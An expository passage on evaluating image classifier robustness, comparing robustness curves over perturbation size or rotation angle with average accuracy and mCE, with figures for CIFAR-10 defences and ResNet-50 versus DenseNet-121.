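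Current rankings still have this problem. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) write that "Robustness is a function, not a point". When they varied ε, the limit on pixel change, for one measure of that change, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking.

A robustness curve also avoids the trouble with recoveries. It counts an image as failed once any change up to ε causes an error, so the image stays failed however the classifier behaves at larger sizes. Applied to rotation in one direction, this gives

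share right at every angle from 0° to θ = share of images with θ₊(x) > θ

This equality always holds, apart from failures that the sweep misses. On the curve, an image that fails only at 5° counts the same as one that fails at every angle from 5° onward. Plotting ordinary accuracy on the same axes reveals the difference, because the vertical distance between the two curves at any angle is the share of images that failed at a smaller angle but are classified correctly at this one. At 20° that distance is zero for model A and 50 percentage points for model B. A tester who has saved whether each image passed at each angle can draw both curves without running the classifier again.

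The curve is much harder to obtain for pixel changes, because each image needs its own search over thousands of pixel values for the smallest change that causes an error. Risse and colleagues give the amount of computation this takes as the main limitation. As with ManiFool, the searches can miss smaller changes, so the curve tends to make a model look more robust than it is.

### What averages do well

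A tester can estimate average accuracy without searching for each image's breaking point. Testing each of 10,000 images at one random angle takes 10,000 runs, whereas plotting a curve from 0° to 30° in steps of 2° takes 160,000. If the true average is 82%, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Unlike a breaking point, the average barely changes when a finer sweep finds one narrow band of errors.

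Fixed averages make results comparable across laboratories. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose a standard set of distortions partly to prevent researchers from picking favourable tests or changing the target later. Their average, mCE, can also rank models differently from clean accuracy. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on undamaged photographs (25.6% against 23.9%) but has a lower mCE (73.4% against 76.7%). Even Scionis and colleagues reduce their curves to one number for ranking, based on how far each model falls below the best result at each ε.

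An average is the right measure for some decisions. If a camera takes one picture of each object and every tilt up to 10° is equally likely, average accuracy over that range is the share of objects the system will get right, whether or not the errors fall on the same images at every angle. If small tilts are more common than large ones, the tester should weight the angles accordingly, which a published average over fixed levels does not allow.
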